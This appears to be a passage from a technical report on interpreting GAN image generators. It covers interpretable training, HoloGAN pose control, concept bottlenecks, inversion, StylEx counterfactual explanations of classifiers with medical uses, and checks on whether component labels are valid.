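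Activity in another group's region lowers a unit's score. For example, in a layer with two cells, suppose the unit's own group has the average map (2, 0) and a weight of 1, while another group has the average map (0, 4) and a weight of −1. A unit with the map (3, 0) scores 3 × 2 = 6. If it is also slightly active in the second cell, with the map (3, 1), it scores 6 − 1 × 4 = 2.

The mixture model gives each group one typical map for all pictures, so it sorts units by position, as Besserve and colleagues' influence maps do. The experiments used only aligned faces, which suit this approach.

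After training with 24 groups, the 512 units represented 11 concepts, an average of about 47 units per concept. The method is meant to give each unit a single meaning, even though many units share a concept. In the terms used to score latent spaces, it aims for disentanglement but not completeness.

To test the result, Li and colleagues swapped one group's feature maps between two generated faces, much as Besserve and colleagues did with ordinary generators. They used 200 pairs of faces for each part. Ten volunteers then picked the source of the new mouth, eyes or chin from four candidate pictures, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The comparison included the style-copying method of Collins and colleagues and feature collaging, a 2018 method that pastes a patch of one picture's internal features into another. The last column gives the average squared change per pixel outside the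 mouth divided by the average inside it.

| Method | Mouth (%) | Eyes (%) | Chin (%) | Change outside ÷ inside, mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | 37.9 | 34.6 | – | 1.36 |
| Feature collaging | 56.0 | 45.4 | 46.4 | 0.19 |
| Interpretable StyleGAN | 83.6 | 63.7 | 81.7 | 0.06 |
| Interpretable BigGAN | 89.6 | 82.1 | 92.3 | 0.03 |

The swaps are clearly recognisable and fairly local. A ratio of 0.06 between squared changes means the typical change outside the mouth is about a quarter of the change inside it. (PandA's locality ratio uses totals rather than per-pixel averages, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.) A swap transfers only the shape of a part, because StyleGAN's later layers determine most of its colour. The comparison lacks the most useful control, which would be to group and swap units in the same generators before the extra training. Without that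 control, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the new loss.

This training reduces image quality considerably. The FID rose from 12.86 to 18.81 (46% worse) for a StyleGAN at 128 pixels and from 41.81 to 56.74 (36% worse) for a BigGAN at 64 pixels. Li and colleagues describe this as a small decrease in realism. Some of the BigGAN's decline may have occurred because they restarted its discriminator from scratch. They also tried to repair pictures by adjusting the latent codes to make the feature maps more probable under their model, but this raised the FID slightly further. That isn't very surprising, because the model learns only from the generator's own feature maps, not from those of real photographs.

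### Pose as an input

HoloGAN builds in pose by changing the architecture. An ordinary generator works with flat feature maps, so it has to learn from pictures how a face changes as it turns. HoloGAN starts with a block of features that has depth as well as width and height, and rotates the block before drawing the picture:

$$x = f(R_\theta\, h(z),\, z)$$

Here $h$ is a set of three-dimensional convolutional layers, $R_\theta$ rotates their output by the angle $\theta$, and $f$ turns the result into a flat picture. For 128-pixel images, $h$ outputs a block of at most 16×16×16 cells with 64 channels each. To flatten the rotated block, $f$ joins the channels of the 16 depth cells at each position into one list of 1,024 numbers, and a small network learns which cells are visible from the front. The latent code $z$ acts through styles, as in StyleGAN.

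During training, Nguyen-Phuoc and colleagues draw a random angle for every picture. The discriminator receives no pose information, and the training photographs need no pose labels. The generator can fool the discriminator only if its block looks like a realistic object from every angle in the chosen range. An extra loss, $\lVert z - F(G(z)) \rVert^2$, trains a network $F$ to recover the latent code $z$ from the picture. This loss, which is similar to InfoGAN's idea, encourages the generator to use $z$ for the object's identity and let the rotation set the pose.

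Two ablations show that a three-dimensional grid isn't enough by itself. Without random rotations in training, the generator still made good pictures, but rotating its features afterwards produced nothing meaningful. When $z$ entered at the first layer instead of through styles, the object's identity changed as it turned.

A user of HoloGAN sets the pose angle in degrees and knows before training which input will control it, so they don't have to search the latent space for a pose direction as they would with an ordinary GAN. Changing the latent code only in the three-dimensional layers alters the object's shape, while changing it only in the two-dimensional layers alters texture and lighting.

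As with latent directions, the training photographs limit which views the angle can produce. HoloGAN learned to turn faces from side to side but was worse at tilting them up and down, since few photographs in CelebA show a face from above or below. The user also has to guess the range of angles in the data, and a wrong guess can make the network assign the wrong angles to its pictures.

How HoloGAN's image quality compared with that of ordinary GANs depended on the dataset. Nguyen-Phuoc and colleagues used the kernel inception distance, which is similar to the FID and is also better when lower. At 64 pixels, HoloGAN's score for faces, multiplied by 100, was 2.87, compared with 1.63 for the best of three ordinary GANs. For chairs it was 1.54 against 6.36, and for cars 2.16 against 4.78. The ordinary GANs ran with settings tuned for faces, so the face result is probably the fairest comparison.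 They were also weaker designs than StyleGAN, so it is unclear how much image quality HoloGAN loses relative to a strong generator.

Successors such as GRAF (2020) and EG3D (2021) keep the camera position as an input. They compute colour and density at points in space and add these up along each line of sight. EG3D also gives its discriminator an estimated camera pose for each training photograph, so its training relies on more than the photographs.

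### Concept bottlenecks

Training a generator to represent particular named concepts, such as smiling or wavy hair, generally requires labels. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) inserts a layer that represents each concept separately. In StyleGAN, this layer sits after the mapping network, so every later layer receives its output.

For concept $i$, the layer computes two vectors from its input, $w_i^+$ for "present" and $w_i^-$ for "absent". A small network estimates from both the probability $\hat{c}_i$ that the concept is present, and the layer passes on the mixture

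$$w_i = \hat{c}_i\, w_i^+ + (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, w_i^-$$

Suppose that for smiling, $w^+ = (4, 0)$, $w^- = (0, 2)$ and the probability $\hat{c}$ is 0.25. The layer passes on the mixture, (1, 1.5). To add a smile, the user sets $\hat{c}$ to 1, and the layer passes on (4, 0) instead.

No list of concepts covers everything in a picture, so the layer also passes on an extra vector $w_{k+1}$ for whatever the $k$ named concepts leave out. The loss is

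$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \beta L_{\text{orth}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the generator's usual loss, $L_{\text{con}}$ penalises wrong concept probabilities, and $L_{\text{orth}}$ is the average absolute cosine between the extra vector and each concept vector. The concept labels belong to real photographs, so the GAN version also needs an encoder that turns photographs into latent codes. Labelling about 20% of the training set was enough to match the control achieved with full labels.

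To measure control, Ismail and colleagues took 1,000 generated pictures for each concept in which a classifier did not find that concept. They then switched the concept on and counted how often the classifier found it. They compared the results with those of a conditional GAN and ACGAN, which both receive the labels as input. ACGAN's discriminator also has to predict the labels.

| Concept found after switching it on (%) | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
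|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 5.4 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| ACGAN | 18.5 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Concept bottleneck GAN | 21.3 | 25.6 | 23.1 |

The bottleneck does better, especially with 40 concepts, but it still fails about three times out of four on average. Its success rate varies widely by concept. Switching on "male" worked in 53.7% of faces, but switching on "mouth open" worked in only 8.2%, compared with 13.5% for ACGAN. When the researchers changed five attributes at once, ACGAN scored 55.0% and the bottleneck 36.0%. The measure checks only the target concept, so an edit that achieved it would count as a success even if it changed the whole face.

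Adding a bottleneck to StyleGAN2 barely affected image quality. FID rose from 9.0 to 9.1 for faces and from 16.4 to 16.7 for birds. However, Ismail and colleagues list the bottleneck StyleGAN2 separately from the bottleneck GAN in the steering comparison, so these figures don't show that one generator achieved both this image quality and the steering results.

The layer also reveals some faults during training. When Ismail and colleagues scrambled the labels for "red" in a set of coloured digits, the loss for "red" stayed high while the loss for "green" fell. With an ordinary generator, researchers have to search separately for concepts it never learned.

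### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni et al., 2025) inserts a small autoencoder into an already trained generator, which avoids training one from scratch. The autoencoder converts the generator's latent code into concept scores plus an extra vector, then converts these back into a latent code. A classifier, rather than a person, labels the generated images.

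Their second method, the concept controller, leaves out the conversion back. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026), which extends concept bottlenecks to molecules, explains that the controller predicts concepts from the latent code and then edits the code by following the gradient of that prediction, as in an adversarial attack. If the predictor were linear, the gradient would point the same way for every picture, giving a fixed latent direction like InterFaceGAN's. Like an adversarial attack, an edit could change the prediction without changing the concept, so a separate classifier should check the edited picture.

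### What the concepts leave out

If the extra vector contains information about smiling, switching off the smile in the concept vector may not remove it from the picture. Ismail and colleagues' cosine term is meant to prevent this, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose the concept vector is $(s, 0)$ and the extra vector is $(0, s)$, where $s$ is the strength of the smile. Their cosine is zero, yet $s$ can be read exactly from either one. Changing $s in the concept vector leaves the old value in the extra vector, and the later layers may still use it. This could be one reason so many interventions fail.

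The concept vectors can also encode information unrelated to their concepts. Both $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ depend on the latent code, so the vector for "smiling" could also encode the lighting or the background. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this leakage as a limitation.

Removing the extra vector reduced the steering success rate from 25.6% to 16.5% and worsened the FID, which rose to 44.1. Without that vector, the concept vectors probably had to represent the rest of the image as well, which would make them harder to control.

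Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CoCo-Bot*, argue that any such extra channel undermines interpretability, and propose a post-hoc bottleneck without one. They give each concept $k$ an energy $e_k$, a learned function of StyleGAN2's latent code $v$, and generate a code by starting from random noise and repeatedly stepping downhill:

$$v_{t-1} = v_t - \eta\, \nabla_{v_t} \sum_k \omega_k\, e_k(v_t, t)$$

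The weight $\omega_k$ is 1 for a concept the user wants and −0.001 for one the user wants to exclude. On 5,000 faces with eight concepts, the pictures matched the intended concepts 75.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for Kulkarni and colleagues' autoencoder. The FIDs were 9.74 and 9.77, respectively. The match percentages count all the concepts, including any that already had the right value, so they aren't comparable to the 25.6% above.

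Kim and colleagues say that all the information now passes through explicit concepts. That can't be literally true, because eight yes-or-no concepts have only $2^8 = 256$ combinations and the generator makes far more than 256 faces. The rest of each face, such as its background and most of its identity, must come from the random starting code, so unnamed information still reaches the picture even though the method has removed the extra vector. A revised version, *EnCoBo*, repeats the claim and adds experiments on birds.

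### A concept classifier built on StyleGAN codes

In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a generator to make a classifier's concepts easier to check. Their system, GenCBM, trains a StyleGAN on medical images and trains an encoder to find a W+ code for each real image. A linear step reduces the code for each of the 14 layers from 512 numbers to 32, and a second linear step combines these into a score for each concept, such as a sign of melanoma. GenCBM uses the concept labels only to train the classifier, not the generator.

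To locate a concept in a picture, GenCBM moves the code several different distances along the concept's direction and generates a picture at each distance. It compares each picture with the unedited reconstruction, marks the pixels that changed most, and keeps those marked in at least five comparisons. Using several distances helps because a large step may also change correlated features, while a small one may change too little to see.

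The classifier was about as accurate as existing ones. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 63% for seven concepts in skin images, the same as the best competing method. For 14 concepts in chest X-rays, it was 39%, the same as a standard concept bottleneck classifier.

The evidence for its localisation is weaker. Fang and colleagues call it the most accurate and fine-grained of the methods they compared, but they support this only with example images, although they could have computed an IoU against the concept regions annotated in the skin dataset. The maps also look precise partly because each comparison marks only the top 5% of pixels. A large lesion therefore can't be fully marked in any one comparison, and a diffuse change still produces a compact region. The marked pixels show what the generator changes along the classifier's direction. That direction may also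 change a second sign of disease that usually accompanies the first, just as the age direction adds glasses, and the map would then include both.

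## Applying an interpretation to real photographs and classifiers

So far, this report has described units, directions, style channels and factors using generated pictures, whose latent codes are known. Turning the head in a real photograph, or using the generator to explain a classifier's decision about it, first requires finding a latent code for the photograph by inversion.

### Searching for a code or predicting it

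One way to invert a photograph $x$ is to start from some code, compare the generated picture with the photograph, and adjust the code by gradient descent:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \ell(G(w), x)$$

The loss $\ell$ usually combines the pixel differences between the two pictures with LPIPS, which compares their features inside an image-recognition network. The search can take thousands of steps and must be repeated for each new photograph.

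The other way is to train an encoder, a network that predicts the code in a single pass. This is much faster than searching for the code, but the reconstructions are usually less exact. Another advantage, according to Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, is that an encoder's output varies smoothly with the picture, so its codes stay in a compact region, while a search can stop at an arbitrary point.

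Where an inversion stops matters because many codes produce nearly the same picture. Tov and colleagues generated a picture of a car from a known code in W, then inverted it into W+. The reconstruction looked like the original, but edits that had worked on the original code warped the car when applied to the recovered one. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the usual directions and channels will work on the recovered code.

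### Why the closest reconstruction edits worst

Wu and colleagues searched for codes in W, W+ and S separately. Judged by eye, the reconstructions were closest in S, followed by W+ and then W. Edits looked most natural in W, followed by W+ and then S.

Both results arise because the search has far more numbers to adjust in S than in W. It can therefore match details that no normal code would produce, but it does so with combinations of styles that the generator never received in training. An edit then moves the code even further from those used in training. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder for S and followed it with only 50 steps of search, which removed the encoder's compression artefacts and still allowed clean edits.

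Tov and colleagues measured the trade-off. A code in W+ can depart from W because its 18 vectors differ from one another or because individual vectors are unlike the mapping network's output. Their encoder, e4e, limits both. It predicts one vector plus a small offset for each later layer, and training penalizes the size of the offsets. It is also trained against a discriminator so that every vector resembles the mapping network's output. They compared e4e with a similar encoder that lacked these constraints, and asked 87 people which pictures looked more realistic.

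| Pictures of | LPIPS error, unconstrained | LPIPS error, e4e | Preferred e4e's reconstruction | Preferred e4e's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.17 | 0.23 | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| Cars | 0.32 | 0.32 | 74.3% | 81.7% |
| Horses | 0.36 | 0.45 | 93.5% | 86.5% |

For faces and horses, the constraints made edits more natural but reconstructions less accurate. For cars, they barely reduced accuracy. The participants judged only realism, so they could prefer an edit that no longer looked like the person in the photograph. FID was misleading for edited faces. It was better without the constraints (62.5) than with them (81.1), although most participants preferred the constrained edits.

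A longer search has a similar drawback. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) found that extra search steps brought the reconstruction closer to the photograph but made the result harder to edit, perhaps because the code overfits to that one picture. Staying near W is probably better for interpretation, even if the likeness is rougher, because researchers found most directions and channels using normal codes.

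### Objects that a generator leaves out

Some things are missing from the reconstruction because the generator cannot draw them. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for such gaps by running a segmentation network on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs and comparing how many pixels each of 336 object classes covered. A Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets, lamps and several types of furniture.

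The Fréchet segmentation distance summarises these differences in one number by applying the FID formula to the pixel counts. For bedrooms it was 428.4 for WGAN-GP (an older design), 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.6, so StyleGAN's gap is more than sampling noise. StyleGAN still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. Large objects dominate the score because they cover the most pixels, so a generator can score well and still omit small ones.

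These statistics don't show what happens to a particular photograph. If a person disappears from the reconstruction, the search may simply have missed a suitable code. Bau and colleagues reduced this problem by inverting only the later layers, $f$. Every picture that the whole generator can make is also a picture that $f$ can make from some set of feature maps, so anything $f$ cannot draw is out of reach for the whole generator too. Their method, layer inversion, works as follows:

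1. Train a small network to invert each layer, join these networks into one encoder, and fine-tune it. Use it to estimate a latent code $z_0$ for the photograph.
2. Run the early layers on $z_0$, adding a small adjustment $\delta_i$ after each one, to get the feature maps $r$.
3. Search for the adjustments that minimise $\ell(x, f(r)) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$.

On generated pictures, this method recovered both the picture and the feature maps almost perfectly. On photographs, large human figures vanished, and the scene continued where they had been without blur or distortion. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator cannot draw these objects. This is likely but not certain, because they could verify the method's accuracy only on generated pictures, and the penalty on $\delta_i$ discourages unusual feature maps. A successful reconstruction is even weaker evidence that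 the generator can draw an object, since $f$ can draw things that the whole generator can't.

The generator may also replace an unfamiliar object with a familiar one. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. Anyone who looked only at its feature maps might conclude that the photograph showed a bed. A sensible precaution is to segment the photograph and its reconstruction and interpret only the objects that appear in both.

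### StylEx: finding what changes a classifier's answer

Inversion makes it possible to use a generator to explain an image classifier. One edits a photograph with the generator until the classifier's output changes. The result is called a counterfactual image. A heat map, the more common kind of explanation, marks the regions that affect the output but doesn't show whether their colour, shape or size is responsible.

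*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which makes counterfactual images by changing style channels. An ordinary StyleGAN may not draw the details that a classifier depends on, so StylEx trains a new one together with an encoder $E$, while the classifier $C$ stays fixed. The generator receives the encoder's code for a photograph and the classifier's output, and reconstructs the photograph as $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. The loss is

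$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x') \,\Vert\, C(x)\big]$$

The first two terms are StyleGAN2's usual adversarial loss and regularisation, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ penalises differences between the photograph and its reconstruction. The last term penalises the generator if the classifier gives the two pictures different probabilities.

A search called AttFind then looks for style channels that push the classifier towards a class, such as "dog":

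1. Take pictures that the classifier does not call dogs. Raise and lower each style channel in every picture, and record the change in the "dog" logit.
2. Average the changes for each channel and direction. Discard channels that raise the logit in both directions.
3. Select the channel with the largest average effect, and set aside the pictures in which it raised the logit by more than a threshold.
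4. Repeat with the remaining pictures until there are enough channels or no pictures are left.

Setting aside the pictures whose classification a chosen channel already flips makes the list of channels more varied. If folding the ears flips the classifier's answer for 60 of 100 cats, the next channel is chosen for its effect on the other 40, so one that opens the mouth can be chosen over a second ear channel that works on the same 60. To explain a single photograph, one can rank the channels by their effect on it, or combine them one at a time until the answer flips.

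The next table gives the share of 1,000 pictures for which changing up to ten channels flipped the classifier's prediction. The second figure in each row comes from applying AttFind to an ordinary StyleGAN2. The third also uses an ordinary StyleGAN2, but selects the channels whose values differ most between the classes, following Wu and colleagues.

| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary generator | Channels that differ between classes |
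|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For faces, nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing channels by their effect on the classifier, and the special training adds less than one percentage point. The training is essential for retinas, because without it the generator produced only healthy ones. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 channels to change the classifier's decision on 94% of the pictures.

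*Explaining in Style* also tested whether people could understand the channels. Participants watched two animations of one channel's effect, then chose which of two new animations showed the same channel. They were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for age, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. Guessing would give 50%. For the channels that differ between classes, the figures were 78%, 85%, 65% and 91%. Other participants described each effect in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx channels, every description shared a word, such as "glasses" for the top channel of the age classifier. These studies show that the visible changes are consistent and easy to name, but they don't show that the named change is what affects the classifier.

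### Linking a classifier to a finished generator

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, avoid this by connecting an already trained classifier to StyleGAN-XL, which can generate all the ImageNet classes. They generate 5,000 images for each class they study, record the activations $r$ in the classifier's second-to-last layer, and fit a linear regression that predicts the generator's latent code from them, $\tilde{w} = Br + b$. Changing one unit's activation and generating an image from the new $\tilde{w}$ shows what that unit might represent.

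In a ResNet-50 classifier with 2,048 such units, some units changed mainly one thing, such as the length of a dog's legs, while others changed the snout, ears and head together. Some also affected the classifier's prediction. Wehrheim and colleagues counted a unit as relevant to a class if changing it shifted the predicted probability by more than 0.15 on average, and found a few units relevant to several dog breeds.

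Because the link is linear, raising unit $u$ by $\delta$ always adds $\delta B_u$ to the code, where $B_u$ is the column of $B$ for that unit. Each unit therefore has a fixed latent direction, and moving along it may also change properties that tend to accompany the unit's activity. Running the new picture through the classifier can show whether unit $u$ changed and whether many other units did too.

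Wehrheim and colleagues analysed only generated pictures, because generators still miss some of the variety in real data. They also report that the method doesn't yet work for vision transformers, a newer type of classifier.

### What a counterfactual image shows

A counterfactual image is direct evidence that the classifier responds differently to two pictures, but it is less clear which difference between them matters. If a channel adds glasses and also darkens the eyebrows, the classifier may be responding to either change. StylEx's training could make this worse, because its last loss term rewards any pattern that gives the right classifier output, including one too faint for people to see.

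Testing the same images on other classifiers can help show whether a change exploits a quirk of one network. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* ran this test on tissue images made with a diffusion model, and the outputs of three independent classifiers all shifted in the intended direction. Such agreement makes a quirk unlikely, although the classifiers may still share a bias from their training data.

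The generator also limits what an explanation can include. If it can't generate cushions, no counterfactual image will show that a bedroom classifier depends on them. Inversion can also change the classifier's output, so one should compare the outputs for the photograph and its reconstruction before making any edits.

Even a correct explanation of a classifier may reveal little about the objects in the photograph. Lang and Mosseri (2022) write in *Introducing StylEx* that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". A classifier may have learned an association that exists only in its training set.

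### Medical images and expert review

This distinction matters most in medicine, where a surprising result could be a discovery or could come from a flaw in the data. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then interpreted the changes StylEx made to the images.

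Many changes matched known signs of disease. The cataract classifier responded to spoke-shaped opacities in the lens, and the X-ray classifier to an enlarged heart. Others pointed to confounders. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, probably because anaemia and eye make-up are both more common among women of certain ages. The exposure of an X-ray affected whether the classifier classified it as abnormal, perhaps because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients.

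The panel also found possible new signs, such as paler eyelid margins in people with poorly controlled blood sugar, which might reflect changes in the eyelids' oil glands. These are hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues stress that their method does not establish causes. The panel couldn't interpret some of the changes, and large edits could look unrealistic. The examples therefore show that the method can find meaningful features, but not how often it does.

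*CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) cut the search from 12 hours to 5 minutes by testing eight principal directions of the style space instead of 3,040 separate channels. The method still flipped the classifier's prediction for 91 to 95% of chest X-rays, compared with 94 to 96% for AttFind. Radiologists listed the signs of three diseases, then found most of the main ones in ten healthy X-rays edited along three directions per disease. However, the sample was small, the radiologists knew which signs to look for, and they had no edits along random directions for comparison.

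One edit towards an enlarged heart also added a pacemaker. Atad and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. But each of their directions changes many style channels, so the generator may have added the pacemaker because pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur together, while the classifier responded only to the heart. Adding a pacemaker without enlarging the heart would distinguish between these explanations.

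Some newer methods leave out the classifier. He, Lesné and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets*, split each StyleGAN code into a part common to healthy people and patients and a part specific to patients. Swapping the second part adds or removes signs of disease. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) uses a similar approach on three medical datasets and takes 0.25 seconds per image. These images show how two groups differ, but they explain a classifier only if one also measures its response to them. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, also aims to show all the visible signs of a disease, including signs a classifier can ignore, and tests a GAN on tuberculosis and brain-tumour images.

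*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) instead builds the images from the classifier alone, so no generator can introduce errors. Whether clinicians find these images useful for checking a classifier has not yet been tested.

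## Checking whether an interpretation is true of the generator

A component's label can be wrong even if the component matches an object and editing it changes that object. Someone may have picked the component out of thousands because a few pictures looked good, or the edit may put the generator into a state it never reaches by itself. The following checks apply to units, latent directions, style channels and factors.

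### Is the component unique?

Suppose someone finds that the first number in a Gaussian latent code controls smiling and the second controls age. An equally good generator exists for which neither statement is true. Take any rotation matrix $Q$ and define

$$G'(z) = G(Q^T z)$$

If the numbers in $z$ are independent standard Gaussians, the covariance matrix of $z$ is $I$, and so is that of $Q^T z$, because $Q^T I Q = I$. The rotated code therefore has the same distribution as the original, and $G'$ makes every picture as often as $G$ does. We couldn't tell from any number of pictures which generator made them. But if $Q$ turns the first two axes by 45°, a step of 1 along the first axis of $G'$ moves the code of $G$ by 0.71 along the smiling axis and 0.71 along the age axis.

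Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general version. If a code has at least two numbers and they are independent, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u$$

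Changing any one number in $z$ changes every number in $f(z)$. Such an $f$ also exists for distributions that a rotation would alter, such as the uniform distribution, because one can convert each number to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. A method that learns only from pictures can't distinguish $z$ from $f(z)$, and a result that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels is impossible without inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others.

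Someone interpreting a finished generator has its weights as well as its pictures, so they can test what any direction does. If $n$ is a smile direction in $G$, then $Qn$ is a smile direction in $G'$. The rotation argument therefore undermines the assumption that the individual numbers in the code are natural parts of the generator, but not the claim that a particular direction controls smiling.

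The best reply is that training and architecture can favour certain axes. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real data, so training may in practice reach a disentangled solution. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give an architectural reason. If only a linear step follows a representation, the weights of that step can compensate for any rotation, so the architecture favours no axis. A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry and makes the units what they call a privileged basis. This encourages concepts to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it.

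By this reasoning, units and style channels are more likely than the numbers in Z to represent single concepts. The ratings that Voynov and Babenko collected are consistent with this. The coordinate axes scored much higher than random directions in BigGAN, which feeds separate parts of the code to different layers, but not in Progressive GAN, where the code enters once through a linear step.

For units, one can test directly whether most directions in a layer correspond to concepts. In *Network Dissection* (2017), the forerunner of GAN Dissection, Bau, Zhou and colleagues took the 256 units of a scene classifier's last convolutional layer and replaced them with mixtures produced by a random rotation. If most directions corresponded to concepts, the mixtures should have matched about as many different concepts as the original units. They matched 80% fewer, and the number fell gradually as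 the rotation increased. The rotation destroyed no information, since the next layer can undo it. In a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the researchers retrained the layers above and got an accuracy of 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the originals.

This test was run on a classifier, so the result may not carry over to generators. It is easy to repeat on a generator by rotating a layer's units, dissecting the mixtures, and counting the labels again. Even a large drop in the number of labels wouldn't make the units the only correct description of the layer. Chen and colleagues divide the layers of BigGAN and StyleGAN into components for sets of patches, and their description and a list of unit labels could both be accurate.

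### Does it carry only one concept?

Elhage and colleagues call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. One of their toy networks has to store five features in two dimensions. It keeps only the two most important features when the features are usually active. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. The cosine between neighbouring directions is $\cos 72° = 0.31$, so one active feature makes its neighbours look 31% active. This interference is tolerable because two features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out small values.

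Most scenes contain no fireplace and no dome, so objects are sparse in the same sense, and superposition in generators is plausible. But a unit with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that units also have several meanings if the features are merely rotated relative to them.

*Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) provides the clearest evidence that a single GAN unit can have several meanings. Its generator receives a latent code and the number of one of 100 clusters of similar training pictures. The researchers dissected the generator separately for 20 clusters and found units that draw people in one cluster and trees in another. In one layer, 663 of the 1,024 units changed concept between clusters, compared with 562 in a similar generator that receives class labels. Units for water and sky tended to keep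 their meaning.

These counts may be too high. A label can also change because of segmenter errors, or because two concepts have almost the same IoU. Relabelling one cluster with new images would show how many labels change for these reasons alone. The cluster number also makes it easier for a generator to reuse a unit for different concepts, and an unconditional generator isn't given a cluster number.

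Tousi and colleagues found units with mixed concepts in an unconditional Progressive GAN. They took the 20 images, out of 20,000, that activated a unit most, averaged their feature maps, and generated an image from the average. The result was recognisable for some units but blurry for others, whose top 20 images had no obvious concept in common.

A polysemantic unit can still be useful if its label includes the kind of picture it applies to. For example, a unit that draws trees in church pictures and people elsewhere can be correctly labeled "tree in church pictures". Researchers can find these restrictions by labeling the unit separately for different kinds of picture. If the label changes, a group of units or a latent direction may isolate the concept better.

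### Could the training data have separated the concepts?

If everyone with glasses in a training set were old and everyone without them were young, a generator could reproduce the set perfectly with one component for both glasses and age. Calling that component "glasses" rather than "old age" would be arbitrary. Correlations in real data are weaker. The training data for Shen and colleagues' generator included some young people with glasses, but not many, and the generator's directions for age and glasses overlap.

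This matters especially when researchers use edited pictures as evidence about something else. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used StyleGAN2 to study errors in gender classifiers. Photographs are hard to use for this because attributes in them are correlated. For example, in a benchmark made from portraits of Scandinavian and African members of parliament, almost no light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that fails on short-haired women would therefore fail more often on dark-skinned women, even if skin colour had no effect.

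Balakrishnan and colleagues instead generated grids of faces, called transects, in which, for example, skin tone varied along one axis and hair length along the other. They used human labels to find the directions because a classifier could have passed on the correlations they wanted to avoid. Since an edit could change more than its target, they also had people rate the finished pictures and used these ratings to adjust for other attributes that had changed.

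On photographs, the classifiers' errors seemed to depend on gender and skin colour, whereas on the transects they depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair. This disagreement alone doesn't show which result is right. The adjustment covers only attributes that somebody rated, and StyleGAN2 tended to generate Caucasian-looking faces, so its darker-skinned faces may be less representative. The precautions also require a lot of human annotation. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), which applied a similar approach to face recognition, needed 555,000 annotations for 10,200 synthetic faces, or about 54 per face.

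A smaller version of this check is practical for most interpretations. One can list the concepts that usually accompany the target and measure how much each changes when the component is edited, as Attribute Dependency does, but with labels that don't come from the predictor used to find the component. The most informative pictures contain only one of two concepts that usually occur together, such as glasses without old age.

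### Does the intervention leave the generator's normal states?

Training shapes the later layers only for feature maps that the earlier layers produce. Suppose two units always have the same value $a$. A later layer could compute either $r_1$ or $3r_1 - 2r_2$, and both would give $a$ in every normal picture. If an experimenter sets $r_2$ to zero, the first formula still gives $a$, but the second gives $3a$. The experimenter would conclude that unit 2 does nothing in the first generator and suppresses an object in the second, although the two generators make exactly the same pictures. The result is true of the weights, but it explains little about how the generators make ordinary pictures.

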